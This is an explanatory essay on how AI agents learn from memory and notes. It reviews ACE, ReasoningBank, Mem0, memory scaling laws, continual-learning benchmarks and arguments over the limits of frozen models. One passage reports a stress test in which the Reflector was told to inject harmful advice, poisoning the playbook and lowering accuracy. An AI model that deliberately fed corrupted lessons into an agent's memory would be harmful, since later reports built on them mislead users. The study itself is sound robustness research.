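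The 59.5% is a little inflated because the agent began the test with a playbook from earlier practice. Starting with an empty playbook, it scored 56.1%, still well above Dynamic Cheatsheet.

Most of ACE's advantage seems to come from leaving old entries unchanged. On the easier half of AppWorld, the average score was 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% when ACE rewrote the playbook each time and 70.3% when it added entries separately. The longer playbook more than doubled the input tokens during testing, but caching reduces the cost. In a trial with GPT-5.1, 92% of the input came from the cache.

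The gain was smaller on BIRD-SQL, a test of questions that require a database query. Practising on 1,000 examples raised accuracy from 47.8% to 52.9%, and GEPA reached 52.2%. The questions come from many databases, so much of what an agent learns about one may be useless for the next. An agent that works with the same database every day should benefit more.

Zhang and colleagues describe pruning as part of the method, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) found that the released code only added entries and did not prune them effectively. It therefore capped the playbook at 100 entries in its own experiments.

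### Who decides whether an attempt succeeded?

The agent's first query in the March example ran without an error. An agent that relied on error messages would have recorded it as a success and saved the false lesson that adding up "amount" gives sales in dollars. Every later report might then be wrong by a factor of 100.

ACE's results depended on the quality of its feedback. In AppWorld, running the code reveals many mistakes, so ACE did nearly as well without correct answers as with them. In the financial labelling test, a wrong label produces no error message. When ACE learned during that test without correct answers, its accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 70.7% for the model without ACE. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback can pollute the playbook.

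ReasoningBank appears more tolerant of judging errors. Its judge was right about 72.7% of the shopping tasks, and results were similar with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. But the simulated errors were random. A real judge that doesn't account for the amounts being in cents will approve the same wrong total every time, and the memory store will fill with wrong lessons that are consistent with one another.

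A related test of ACE supports this concern. Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to give harmful advice at regular intervals. Accuracy on the labelling test fell only from 78.3% to 76.1% when it did so once every five steps, but fell to 66.7% when it did so at every step. An agent can apparently cope with occasional bad advice, but not with constant bad advice. The most valuable feedback in the database example is therefore the manager's complaint, because the manager has independent knowledge of the company's sales.

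### When should an agent generalise?

The agent could write that this column is in cents, that this company stores money in cents, or that it should always check units. The first lesson is certainly true but has few uses. The second would help with April's refunds if the refunds table follows the same convention, and would cause a new error if it doesn't. The third is safe anywhere, but the agent has to find out again in each new session that the amounts are in cents.

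ReasoningBank is designed to produce the third kind. Its instructions call for lessons that aren't tied to particular websites or requests, so it would tend to leave out the fact about the orders table. ACE deliberately keeps such details. ReasoningBank's advice is probably more useful to an agent that works with a new database every day, and ACE's notes to the company's regular reporting agent. A system could store both.

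*RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, for families of related groups and for all tasks. A rule should move to a broader playbook only when evidence from several groups supports it. An agent that finds amounts in cents in the orders table would need to find them in other tables too before treating cents as the company's convention.

Generalising too often can also make a lesson less useful. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that when a language model repeatedly rewrites memories, they become more useful at first and then less useful, while raw records can remain competitive. It recommends keeping links from a general rule to the episodes that support it, as the simulated townspeople did. If the agent later finds a table in dollars, it can follow the links, see that the rule came from two tables and correct the rule.

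A general lesson costs something to write, so it should be worth the effort. The same paper gives the average cost of using a memory N times as

(cost of creating it + cost of maintaining it) / N + cost per use.

Suppose a careful lesson takes 6,000 more tokens to write than a copy of the raw record, but saves 500 tokens each time the agent reads it. If the lesson needs no maintenance, it makes up for the extra tokens after 12 uses. For a question that nobody will ask again, saving the raw record uses fewer tokens.

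### When new evidence contradicts a note

Suppose that in September the company moves to a new system that stores amounts in dollars. The function monthly_sales still divides by 100, so it reports $380 instead of $38,000. A store that only grows will contain both "orders.amount is in cents" and "orders.amount is in dollars". ACE can mark the old entry as harmful, but one harmful mark may have little effect when the entry already has forty helpful ones from before September.

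The right correction depends on why the notes disagree. If the old note was always wrong, the agent should correct or delete it. If the facts have changed, the agent should give the old note an end date, because it may still have to read last year's archive, where the amounts are in cents. If each note is true of a different table, the agent should specify which table each one covers. When the evidence doesn't show which case applies, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends keeping both notes, with their sources.

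Some newer systems build in this distinction. Graphiti, the software behind the memory system Zep, stores when a fact was valid separately from the evidence for it, so it can mark a fact as outdated without erasing it. But correcting a note doesn't correct what the agent has already written from it. After the correction about dollars, the agent also has to update the monthly_sales function and any summary that mentions cents. Unless these are linked to the note, the agent may keep running the old code.

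### Can an agent learn how to manage its memory?

In all the designs so far, experience changes what the store contains but not how the system decides what to store. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, from October 2026, distinguishes three kinds of memory policy. A prescribed policy follows fixed rules, such as keeping the last three reflections. A deliberative policy uses a language model to decide each case, as Mem0 and ReasoningBank do. A learned policy changes based on whether its earlier decisions led to better results.

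Several systems now learn how to manage their memory. AgeMem and Memory-R1 use reinforcement learning to train a model to choose among operations such as writing and deleting memories. MemRL learns how useful each memory has been, so retrieval no longer depends on similarity alone. If the note about cents keeps leading to correct reports, while notes about slow queries keep resembling the request without helping, the note about cents should eventually rank higher. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposed similar training.

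It is hard to tell which decision deserves the credit. A note written in March might not help until May, after the agent has written hundreds of others, and a successful report doesn't show which notes contributed to it. Training also usually happens before deployment, so the agent won't get better at note-taking as it works.

A policy that kept adapting would add a second loop,

πₜ₊₁ = U(πₜ, F),

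where F is the feedback on later tasks and U is the rule for changing the policy. One system, Recuris, has a separate agent that proposes new rules after failures and adopts them only if they pass a check. Such methods still depend heavily on trial and error. The stability-plasticity dilemma also returns at this level, because a policy that changes too readily may start deleting useful notes after a few unlucky results.

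### A proposed scaling law for memory

The same paper proposes a law for how an agent's errors should fall as its memory grows. It considers four resources: the amount of experience E, the storage capacity B, the amount R that the agent can read for each task, and the computation U spent on writing and maintaining memories. With each measured relative to some reference amount, the law is

ε* − ε∞ ≈ max(a₁E^−α₁, a₂B^−α₂, a₃R^−α₃, a₄U^−α₄).

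On the left, ε* is the lowest error that any memory policy of a given type could achieve, and ε∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The a's and α's are positive numbers to be found by experiment. Because the formula takes the largest of the four terms, only the resource whose shortage adds the most error affects the result. If limited reading adds 20 percentage points of error and limited storage would add only 8, more storage won't help until the agent can read more.

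The paper derives the storage term for a simple case. It assumes that each question needs one fact, and that the probability of needing the i-th most popular fact is proportional to 1/iˢ, where s is greater than 1. If the agent stores the most popular facts first, the share of questions it can't answer falls roughly in proportion to B^−(s−1), where B is the amount of storage. When s is 2, doubling the storage halves that share. A few columns in a company's database probably account for most questions, so even a small store could be useful.

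The law is still a hypothesis. The curves that illustrate it are synthetic, and no one has measured its exponents for a real agent. Some experiments fit the general idea. On LoCoMo, the test of long conversations, letting the model read 2,048 tokens instead of 512 improved its score by 3.8 percentage points when the store held the full history, but by only 0.9 points when the store held an eighth of the history.

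Another experiment in the paper is harder to explain, because memory helped the agent at first and later hurt it. An agent with Mem0 answered the same 50 questions at several points as it worked through a series of training dialogues. After 64 dialogues, it scored about 3 percentage points higher than the same agent with its memory reset. After 128, it scored about 10 points lower, and after 256, nearly 12 points lower. The memories took up less than half the available space, so the agent hadn't run out of storage.

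The law can't predict this decline if the tasks stay the same, because in the formula more experience never increases the error. The decline doesn't refute the law, though, because the law describes the best possible policy, and Mem0's may have been far from the best. That makes the law hard to test and of limited use for predicting how any particular agent will do. Consolidating the Mem0 agent's memories every 16 or 64 dialogues cut them to about half their size, but the agent still finished below its score with no accumulated memory.

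## Do agents with memory improve with practice?

Researchers can test whether an agent has learned from experience by running the same system twice on the same tasks, once with the experience it has accumulated and once without. A single run isn't enough, because a strong model might have scored well from the start, and a rising score may only mean that the later tasks were easier.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference gain:

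gain = score with experience − score without experience.

An easy problem raises both scores, so its easiness cancels out. To compare tasks with different scales, they average each score over all the problems and divide by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with − average without) / (maximum − average without).

An agent whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.55 out of 1 has a normalised gain of 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, so it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

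One of their tasks, a series of 120 poker hands, shows why the measure is needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 340 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) with the record of all earlier hands in its context, and 317 when it started every hand afresh. Its experience therefore added only 23, which is close to the margin of error. GPT-5.4 won 96 with its history and 134 without it, so most of Sonnet's lead in the runs with history did not come from learning about its opponents.

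### Six jobs with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, from June 2026, has six tasks, each a sequence of 12 to 120 problems. The problems in a task share a hidden structure that no model could have learned in training. Domain experts checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. Correct answers score higher when they take fewer queries, and wrong answers score nothing. The database changes after question 20. For instance, a new column holds the current electronics prices, but the old column remains, so an agent that relies on its earlier notes may use outdated prices.

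In the other tasks, agents fix 19 bugs in two software projects, work out from 90 scans which radio channels are in use, forecast sales for three furniture shops, play poker against opponents with fixed habits, and estimate survival from 20 studies of a fictional disease. Conditions change partway through these tasks too. The poker opponent, for example, changes four times, twice back to an earlier one.

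The simplest system, which keeps the full history in the context, had a normalised gain of 25.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest of the twelve systems tested. A notepad that the same model kept updating gained 18.2%. ACE, which adds separate entries to a playbook, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most, at $62.80 for a run through all six tasks. With the same model as ACE, keeping the full history gained 20.1% and cost $18.40.

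Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform ACE and the notepad, but Mem0, which extracts and retrieves individual facts, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4 at almost the same cost as the full history. Mem0's final scores were somewhat lower than the full history's, though the margins of error overlap.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. The table shows normalised gains in per cent, calculated from the totals Asawa and colleagues report for each task.

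| Task | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Full history, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 71 | 75 | 65 | 57 | 42 | 13 |
| Radio channels | 24 | 23 | 35 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Database questions | 25 | 11 | 44 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Bug fixing | 23 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Disease studies | 7 | 16 | −13 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
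| Poker | 3 | −25 | 7 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 25.4 | 18.2 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 8.6 |

Memory helped most where it supplied facts that a fresh agent couldn't get. In the sales task, the agent receives only one shop's records for the past year, and the company discards older ones. An agent that had saved the older records had more data to forecast from. In the radio task, a transmitter may go silent for long periods, so an agent has to remember that it exists. The poker and disease tasks depend more on drawing the right conclusion from experience and acting on it, and most systems gained little or did worse on them. These results fit the earlier distinction between recalling a fact and acquiring a skill.

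The notepad did real damage at poker. Sonnet won 317 big blinds without its notes and 115 with them.

On the other hand, the notepad's gain on the disease studies is doubtful. Its total score rose from −1.58 without notes to −0.78 with them, but the same model scored +0.58 in the full-history system when it had no history. Neither system had any experience in the two baseline runs, so the difference between −1.58 and +0.58 must come from the notepad's set-up or from chance, and Asawa and colleagues ran each baseline only once. If the notepad had started from +0.58, its average gain over the six tasks would have been about 7% instead of 18.2%.

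### How the agents went wrong

In the sales task, one agent gave too much weight to its latest score. After scoring 0.945 on a round of 75 forecasts, it decided it had been too optimistic about several products in New York, including a king-size bed frame. It then forecast flat sales of about 228 a year for the bed frame. When its score fell slightly to 0.936, it concluded that it had been too pessimistic, raised the 2036 forecast from 228 to 321 and predicted growth to 580 by 2040. The agent had years of sales history, which should have outweighed one score covering 75 forecasts.

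In the disease task, another agent had useful information and didn't use it. Each study records only some of the relevant traits, such as family history or education, so the agent has to combine studies to estimate survival for all 36 groups of patients. By the fifteenth study, the agent had seen earlier studies that recorded the traits this one lacked. But it decided that 28 of the groups came from "a different study schema" and gave each of them the same three survival figures. It scored almost the same as if it had ignored the differences between groups.

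In the database task, some agents kept an early belief after feedback had shown it to be wrong, which is the opposite of the sales forecaster's mistake. The change halfway through that task makes some old notes false.

Asawa and colleagues also separated the gain on the first problem after each change from the gain on the problems that followed. The first-problem gain shows whether an agent can apply old lessons to new conditions before it receives any feedback on them. ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 had almost no first-problem gain and improved mostly through repeated exposure to the same conditions. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 carried over the most, though it adapted more slowly afterwards. These results are less certain than the overall gains because each task has only a few changes.

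### Games that contradict common sense

For Learn2Play Bench (October 2026), Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar or counterintuitive rules, to try to prevent agents from succeeding by using what they already knew. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while working hard achieves nothing. Agents with frozen weights played the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each.

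Claude Opus 5.5 had an average peak score of 80.1, compared with 84.3 for the best human player in each game. The older Claude Opus 5 did slightly better, at 81.8, when it ran in Claude Code. The human score is hard to match because it is the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, whereas the agents' scores are averages of three trials. The five best students averaged 75.1, so Opus 5.5 did better than a typical participant. Averaged over all attempts, Opus 5.5 scored 61.0 and the best humans scored 53.5.

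Peak scores are a poor measure of learning, however, because the best of several attempts is usually better than the average. Opus 5 averaged 36.6 but peaked at 53.4 with no memory between attempts. The change from early to late attempts is a better measure. By that measure, Opus 5.5 improved by 23.0 points and the best humans by 21.6.

People and agents seemed to explore differently. In the games that stayed the same, the three best people varied their actions more between attempts than agents did. After doing worse than on the previous attempt, these people set a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents were more likely to repeat a strategy that worked fairly well. Agents did better than the best people in games that needed long sequences of actions or exact calculation.

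### Why summarising can hurt

Li and colleagues compared ways of carrying experience from one attempt to the next. In the table, improvement is the average score in the last two or three attempts minus the average in the first two or three. EvoTest uses past attempts to rewrite both the agent's instructions and a small program that reads the game state. OpenCode is a general harness for coding agents, with files and tools that the model can use as needed.

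| Method | Kimi K3: peak | Average | Improvement | Opus 5: peak | Average | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Raw histories | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 | 66.1 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | +14.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | +8.3 | 60.2 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
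| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 37.0 | +4.8 | 50.7 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
| OpenCode | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |

Among the methods that only manage memory, raw histories led or tied on every measure with Kimi K3. With Opus 5 they led on none; EvoTest had the highest peak and average scores, and ReasoningBank had the largest improvement. So raw histories aren't always best, but they are hard to beat by much. Assuming a maximum score of 100, raw histories had a normalised gain in average score of 24% with Kimi K3 and 18% with Opus 5, compared with 23% for EvoTest with Opus 5.

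A summary can hurt an agent's performance by keeping a conclusion but dropping the evidence for it. In a game called GemForge, players combine ingredients to make valuable gems. After one combination failed, an agent using EvoTest with Opus 5 added a rule to its instructions that forbade many others, including one that would have worked. On later attempts, the agent saw the rule but not the single failure behind it. The rule also kept the agent from running the experiments that would have proved it wrong. An agent with the raw history could at least have noticed that it had tried only one combination.

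OpenCode outperformed every other method in the table with both models. It let the model choose when to look back, which avoided some of the rereading that raw histories require. But it also let the model run calculations and take several actions at once, so better use of past experience may explain only part of its lead.

An agent can learn a correct lesson and still plan badly. In Haunted Inn, Opus 5 learned which rooms were unsafe for which guests but filled the safe rooms without thinking ahead, which left no safe room for a later guest. On the next attempt, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options.

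### Learning within one game

Progress has been fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the controls, rules and aim by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% in the 160 runs described in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

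Much of this improvement came from newer models, but what the harness let them remember also mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

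ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra in September. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the same reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% in the adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the perfect score in November also needed the adapted set-up. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an ARC Prize figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up.

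Summaries can do harm, but compaction helped here because the alternative was to lose the oldest part of the record entirely, which is worse than almost any summary. The model was also still playing the same game, so it had frequent chances to test the summary. A rule carried into a later attempt can go untested for much longer.

These scores aren't gains in the sense defined above, because both set-ups let the model remember something. But nobody tells the model the rules, so it has to learn them to do well. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The people were members of the public with no notepad or code to help them. A frozen model can therefore learn an unfamiliar system from its own experience, in fewer actions than most people, if the system is small and follows fixed rules.

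The result also makes the findings of Continual Learning Bench look dated. Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models it tested, belongs to the generation that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Newer models may learn much more from the same six tasks.

### Taking a lesson somewhere new

ARC-AGI-3 scores each puzzle game separately, so it doesn't show whether playing forty games makes an agent better at the forty-first, as it might for a person. It also doesn't test whether an agent that masters a game can still play it the next day, as a person can.

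Li and colleagues tested a small step in this direction by changing the characters, objects or layout between attempts in half of their games while keeping the underlying rule the same. Opus 5 improved only a little more slowly in these games than when nothing changed (3.5 points per attempt, compared with 4.1), but Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast (2.2, compared with 4.9). In an office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some agents remembered that a choice had worked but not why, so they picked the same position on a menu after the menu had changed.

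*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) requires agents to carry a lesson further. In one part of the benchmark, the agent reads an incomplete story and asks up to 20 questions to find the hidden explanation. After six practice stories, with solutions and sample dialogues to study, it gets a seventh without hints. The benchmark compares performance on that story with and without the earlier practice. Each story has a different explanation, so the agent can transfer only a better way of asking questions.

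Qwen 3.6 Plus improved from 24.5 to 37.1 out of 100, a normalised gain of about 17%. The other four models' scores changed by between −3.8 and +5.9 points, none clearly different from zero. Those models may have learned something too, because the test has only seven stories and can't reliably detect changes smaller than about 10 to 15 points. None of the five is a leading model of late 2026.

In another part of AhaBench, a person teaches an agent a computation and then asks it to do the same computation on new input. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems when the teaching included an explanation and code, but only 6% when it included just the answer. All seven models tested did much worse with the answer alone, though GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did better than with no teaching. So in the earlier sales example, a manager who only sends the correct March total gives the agent much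 less to learn from than one who mentions the cents and the cancelled orders.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closest to ordinary office work. It has 120 tasks based on real jobs, each with five levels. One task is based on the job of an engineer who maintains an old chip design. The agent first lists the bug fixes that affect the chip, then uses this list to explain a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, approve the chip's security and write warnings for customers. It must pass each level to reach the next, and it passes only if its work meets every requirement, with about 27 requirements per level on average.

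The 17 combinations of model and harness kept their stored memory between tasks. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels when it could revise failed work once after feedback, and it finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Feedback and a second try raised the share of levels cleared by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Sonnet 5 in Claude Code gained the most, from 27.0% to 40.2%.

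These increases don't measure learning from accumulated experience, because an agent with no memory of earlier tasks could also do better on a second try, especially after being told which part was wrong. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and describes the missing experiment, a matched run that resets the harness before each task.

The low success rate at the fifth level is also hard to interpret. With feedback, the median system passed the first level 62.5% of the time but completed all five only 8.3% of the time. If the chance of passing stayed at 62.5% on every level, a system would complete all five 9.5% of the time (0.625⁵). So the observed figure is about what we would expect from a system that neither improved nor got worse. But the later levels have more requirements, so some learning could be offsetting the extra difficulty.

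### What the tests can't show about months of work

All the tests of improvement over repeated problems are short compared with a job. Learn2Play Bench allows at most ten attempts at a game. In the sales task of Continual Learning Bench, where gains were largest, the best system's score rose by the third problem and then stayed about the same. Patel's complaint concerns people who are still improving after six months, and we can't learn whether an agent would do that from a test that ends after twelve problems.

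Short tests also favour raw histories, because the whole record usually fits in the context. A record of six months' work wouldn't fit, so the agent would have to rely on the methods that did no better than raw histories in many of these comparisons. We don't know whether raw histories would keep their advantage if the agent had to search them instead of reading them in full.

Most of the tests also give quick, clear feedback, such as a score, a failed program or a lost hand of poker. The main exception is the disease task, where agents never learn how accurate their estimates were, and it was one of the two tasks with the smallest gains. Much of an editor's work also lacks quick, clear feedback.

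Longer tests are expensive. One pass through all of AhaBench costs about $50,000. Asawa and colleagues kept their sequences short partly because longer ones cost more and are harder to check.

AhaBench includes a simulated year in which an agent runs a vending machine business. In the version without special incidents, GPT-5.4's earnings rose from $5.69 a day in the first three months to $7.67 in the last three. Kimi K2.6's earnings fell from $5.89 to $2.86 as it restocked less and waited more. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished $495 ahead on average, but it recovered so late that its mean balance over the year showed a loss of $10. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole year, not just the final profit.

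Even GPT-5.4's rising earnings are weak evidence of learning, because a business that has built up cash and stock can earn more over time even if whoever runs it has learned nothing. At each decision, the agent saw only the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent steps, so it had little long-term memory to learn with. There was also no matching run without that memory for comparison.

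## Is there anything a frozen model cannot learn from notes?

None of these tests covers months of an agent's work, so people who doubt that notes can replace learning often argue from principle. Some limits certainly exist. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer can take in only so much new information from a prompt, however long the prompt is. According to *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026), text prompts of manageable length can adapt a suitably designed transformer to most tasks of bounded size, but not all. The proof uses two questions that need different answers and shows that the model's answers to them become more alike as the prompt grows, so it can't get both right.

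These limits apply to one prompt at a time, and an agent can load different notes for different requests. The proofs also don't identify any ordinary job that exceeds the limits. Two other arguments go further and suggest that frozen models will fail at work people actually do.

### Simulating a million updates

One argument, which people debated online in 2026, compares a frozen model with a system that learns by changing its weights. A standard example is the deep Q network, which learned to play Atari games in 2013. It estimates Q(s, a), the future score it can expect after taking action a in situation s. In essence, it learns by changing its weights w as follows:

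w ← w + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]∇Q(s, a).

Here r is the number of points just scored, s′ is the new situation and a′ is a possible next action. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later points count for less. The bracket measures how wrong the old estimate was, ∇Q is the direction of change that would raise the estimate, and η sets the size of the step. Each update starts from the weights the last one produced, and over about a million updates the network goes from random moves to skilled play.

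Suppose a language model trains on a complete record of this process and learns to predict the network's next move at every stage. Its developers then freeze it and ask it to continue from where the record stops. To keep improving beyond the level of play in the record, the model would have to simulate what the next million updates would do to the game-playing network, using only its own activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.

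Proponents of the argument think no practical model could do this, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. If one layer can perform one update, a model with 80 layers can perform about 80 updates before it has to produce a token. Proponents accept that attention can reproduce a few steps of gradient descent, as in the example of house prices, and that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could discover the learning program and run it.

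Proponents make the same point about human knowledge with a thought experiment. A model is trained on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. It then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its context and has to answer questions that go beyond them. Proponents predict that it will fail, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has to work through that whole chain again for every token.

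However, the model can write notes to itself. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so in an 80-layer model, a result from the last layer can feed another 80 layers. By writing 10,000 tokens, such a model can do up to 800,000 layers of computation in sequence. Once it has worked out that a matrix turns one list of numbers into another, it can write that down and use it in the next step.

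Proponents answer that the model has to understand these notes from scratch each time, as it would a textbook. A student who sent her linear algebra notes back in time to her younger self would not save herself weeks of study. This objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out notes, because at each token the model only needs to understand enough of the subject to take the next step, and a good note can make that step much shorter. For the Atari game, an agent could even write a program that trains a deep Q network and saves the result to a file. The language model's own weights would stay frozen, though proponents could fairly say that the other network had done the learning.

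Another reply is that reinforcement learning can train a model to write notes that suit its own way of reading, much as *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes. Longer training tasks reward the model more for learning something early and using it later. This goes beyond imitation, but it would take a lot of computing power. Those who think notes can't replace weight updates doubt that this would work either, because they think the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to run them. A few small experiments have tried to teach networks to learn without changing their weights. The results are hard to interpret, since a network that has watched another agent master a game may have learned just the winning moves rather than how to learn.

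The argument gives a good reason not to expect a model to acquire years of skill just by predicting what skilled people write, but it doesn't show that a model will fail if it can write notes, test them and rewrite them. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a model can build new concepts on top of other new concepts.

On the scale of a career, people are the only "real" learners we can compare a frozen model with. A deep Q-network of 2013 learned a single game. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties they would want in an agent that learns throughout its life, such as keeping old skills while staying able to learn new ones. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten.

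### Models that have never seen the subject

No one seems to have run the linear algebra experiment, but a few studies come close. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 5 billion weights on 88 billion tokens of web text, filtered to remove anything American schools teach after the fifth grade. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model replied that it was "a cat with two faces".

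The model then attempted maths problems with three worked solutions to similar problems in its context. The solutions helped slightly with elementary-school problems and not at all with harder ones. Written explanations had no effect.

Changing the weights hardly worked either, so this result supports the sceptics less than it seems to. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning improved the model only modestly on the harder problems, whether or not the reinforcement learning included such problems. An otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text gained much more from similar training. This may be partly because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model already finds sometimes. The experiment suggests that pre-training limits what a model can learn later, in context or through changes to its weights. But three examples are much less than a textbook, and Li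 and colleagues point out that learning in context may be weaker in a model this small than in the leading ones.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-weight model trained on English text from before 1931, so it should know nothing of digital computers. They gave models of this kind a few example Python programs and 100 attempts at each of a set of new programming problems. The models solved some problems, but far fewer than matching models trained on the web. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the context included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

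That is a very small program, but the model did use something new from its context, and performance improved slowly but steadily with model size. (A little information about the Second World War did get through the filter.) *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained small models on arithmetic without zero. They struggled to generalise to zero, though training on ordinary language helped. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, whose training data is too broad for anyone to test them in this way.

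Another sceptical argument, that language models have succeeded in mathematics without coming up with useful new concepts, is harder to maintain now than it was in early 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering". In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he released the proof as millions of lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, without a readable explanation. That makes it hard to tell whether the proof contains new concepts.

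The proof is relevant to how far a model can get with written records. It would fill about 60,000 pages, although Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. At 500 tokens a page, that is 30 million tokens, or about thirty times the context window of public models. Unless Claude had a far larger window, the later parts must have relied on earlier results saved outside the context. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and few other jobs have such a reliable check.

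### How many cases must the notes cover?

Xu and colleagues, who made the diary comparison, have a theorem about combining concepts. Suppose an assistant has to predict what happens when a patient takes any two of 100 new drugs. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. The assistant's store contains the answers for n of them, and the theorem generously assumes that it always finds and uses these correctly. For every other pair, it has to reason from the examples it retrieves, and it gets at most a fraction α right. If N is the total number of pairs, its overall accuracy is at most

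n/N + (1 − n/N)α.

To reach a target accuracy of 1 − δ, the store must therefore contain at least

n ≥ (1 − δ − α) / (1 − α) × N

pairs. If α is 0.6 and the target is 90%, the fraction is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The store needs 3,713 of the 4,950 pairs. With 1,000 drugs, it would need 374,625.

A system that learns by changing its weights may need far fewer examples. If it can find the rule that governs the interactions, the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the rule is and how accurate and reliable the system has to be. The number of drugs matters only if the rule gets more complicated as drugs are added.

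However, the requirement for the frozen model depends entirely on α:

| Accuracy on unseen pairs (α) | Pairs needed for 90% accuracy overall |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4,290 |
| 60% | 3,713 |
| 80% | 2,475 |
| 88% | 825 |
| 90% or more | None |

The bound disappears once the model can reason its way to 90% on unseen pairs. Xu and colleagues say this, and they accept that better retrieval, more examples or a rule written in the context can all raise α. So the theorem shows how much generalising badly from its notes limits a model, but not that models do generalise badly.

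They have to be in one case, when the interactions follow no pattern at all. The known pairs then reveal nothing about the others, and the model can only guess. Changing the weights wouldn't help either. For rules that do have a pattern, Xu and colleagues explain that an earlier version of their supporting proof claimed too much. The proof needs an extra condition, and without it someone has to measure α.

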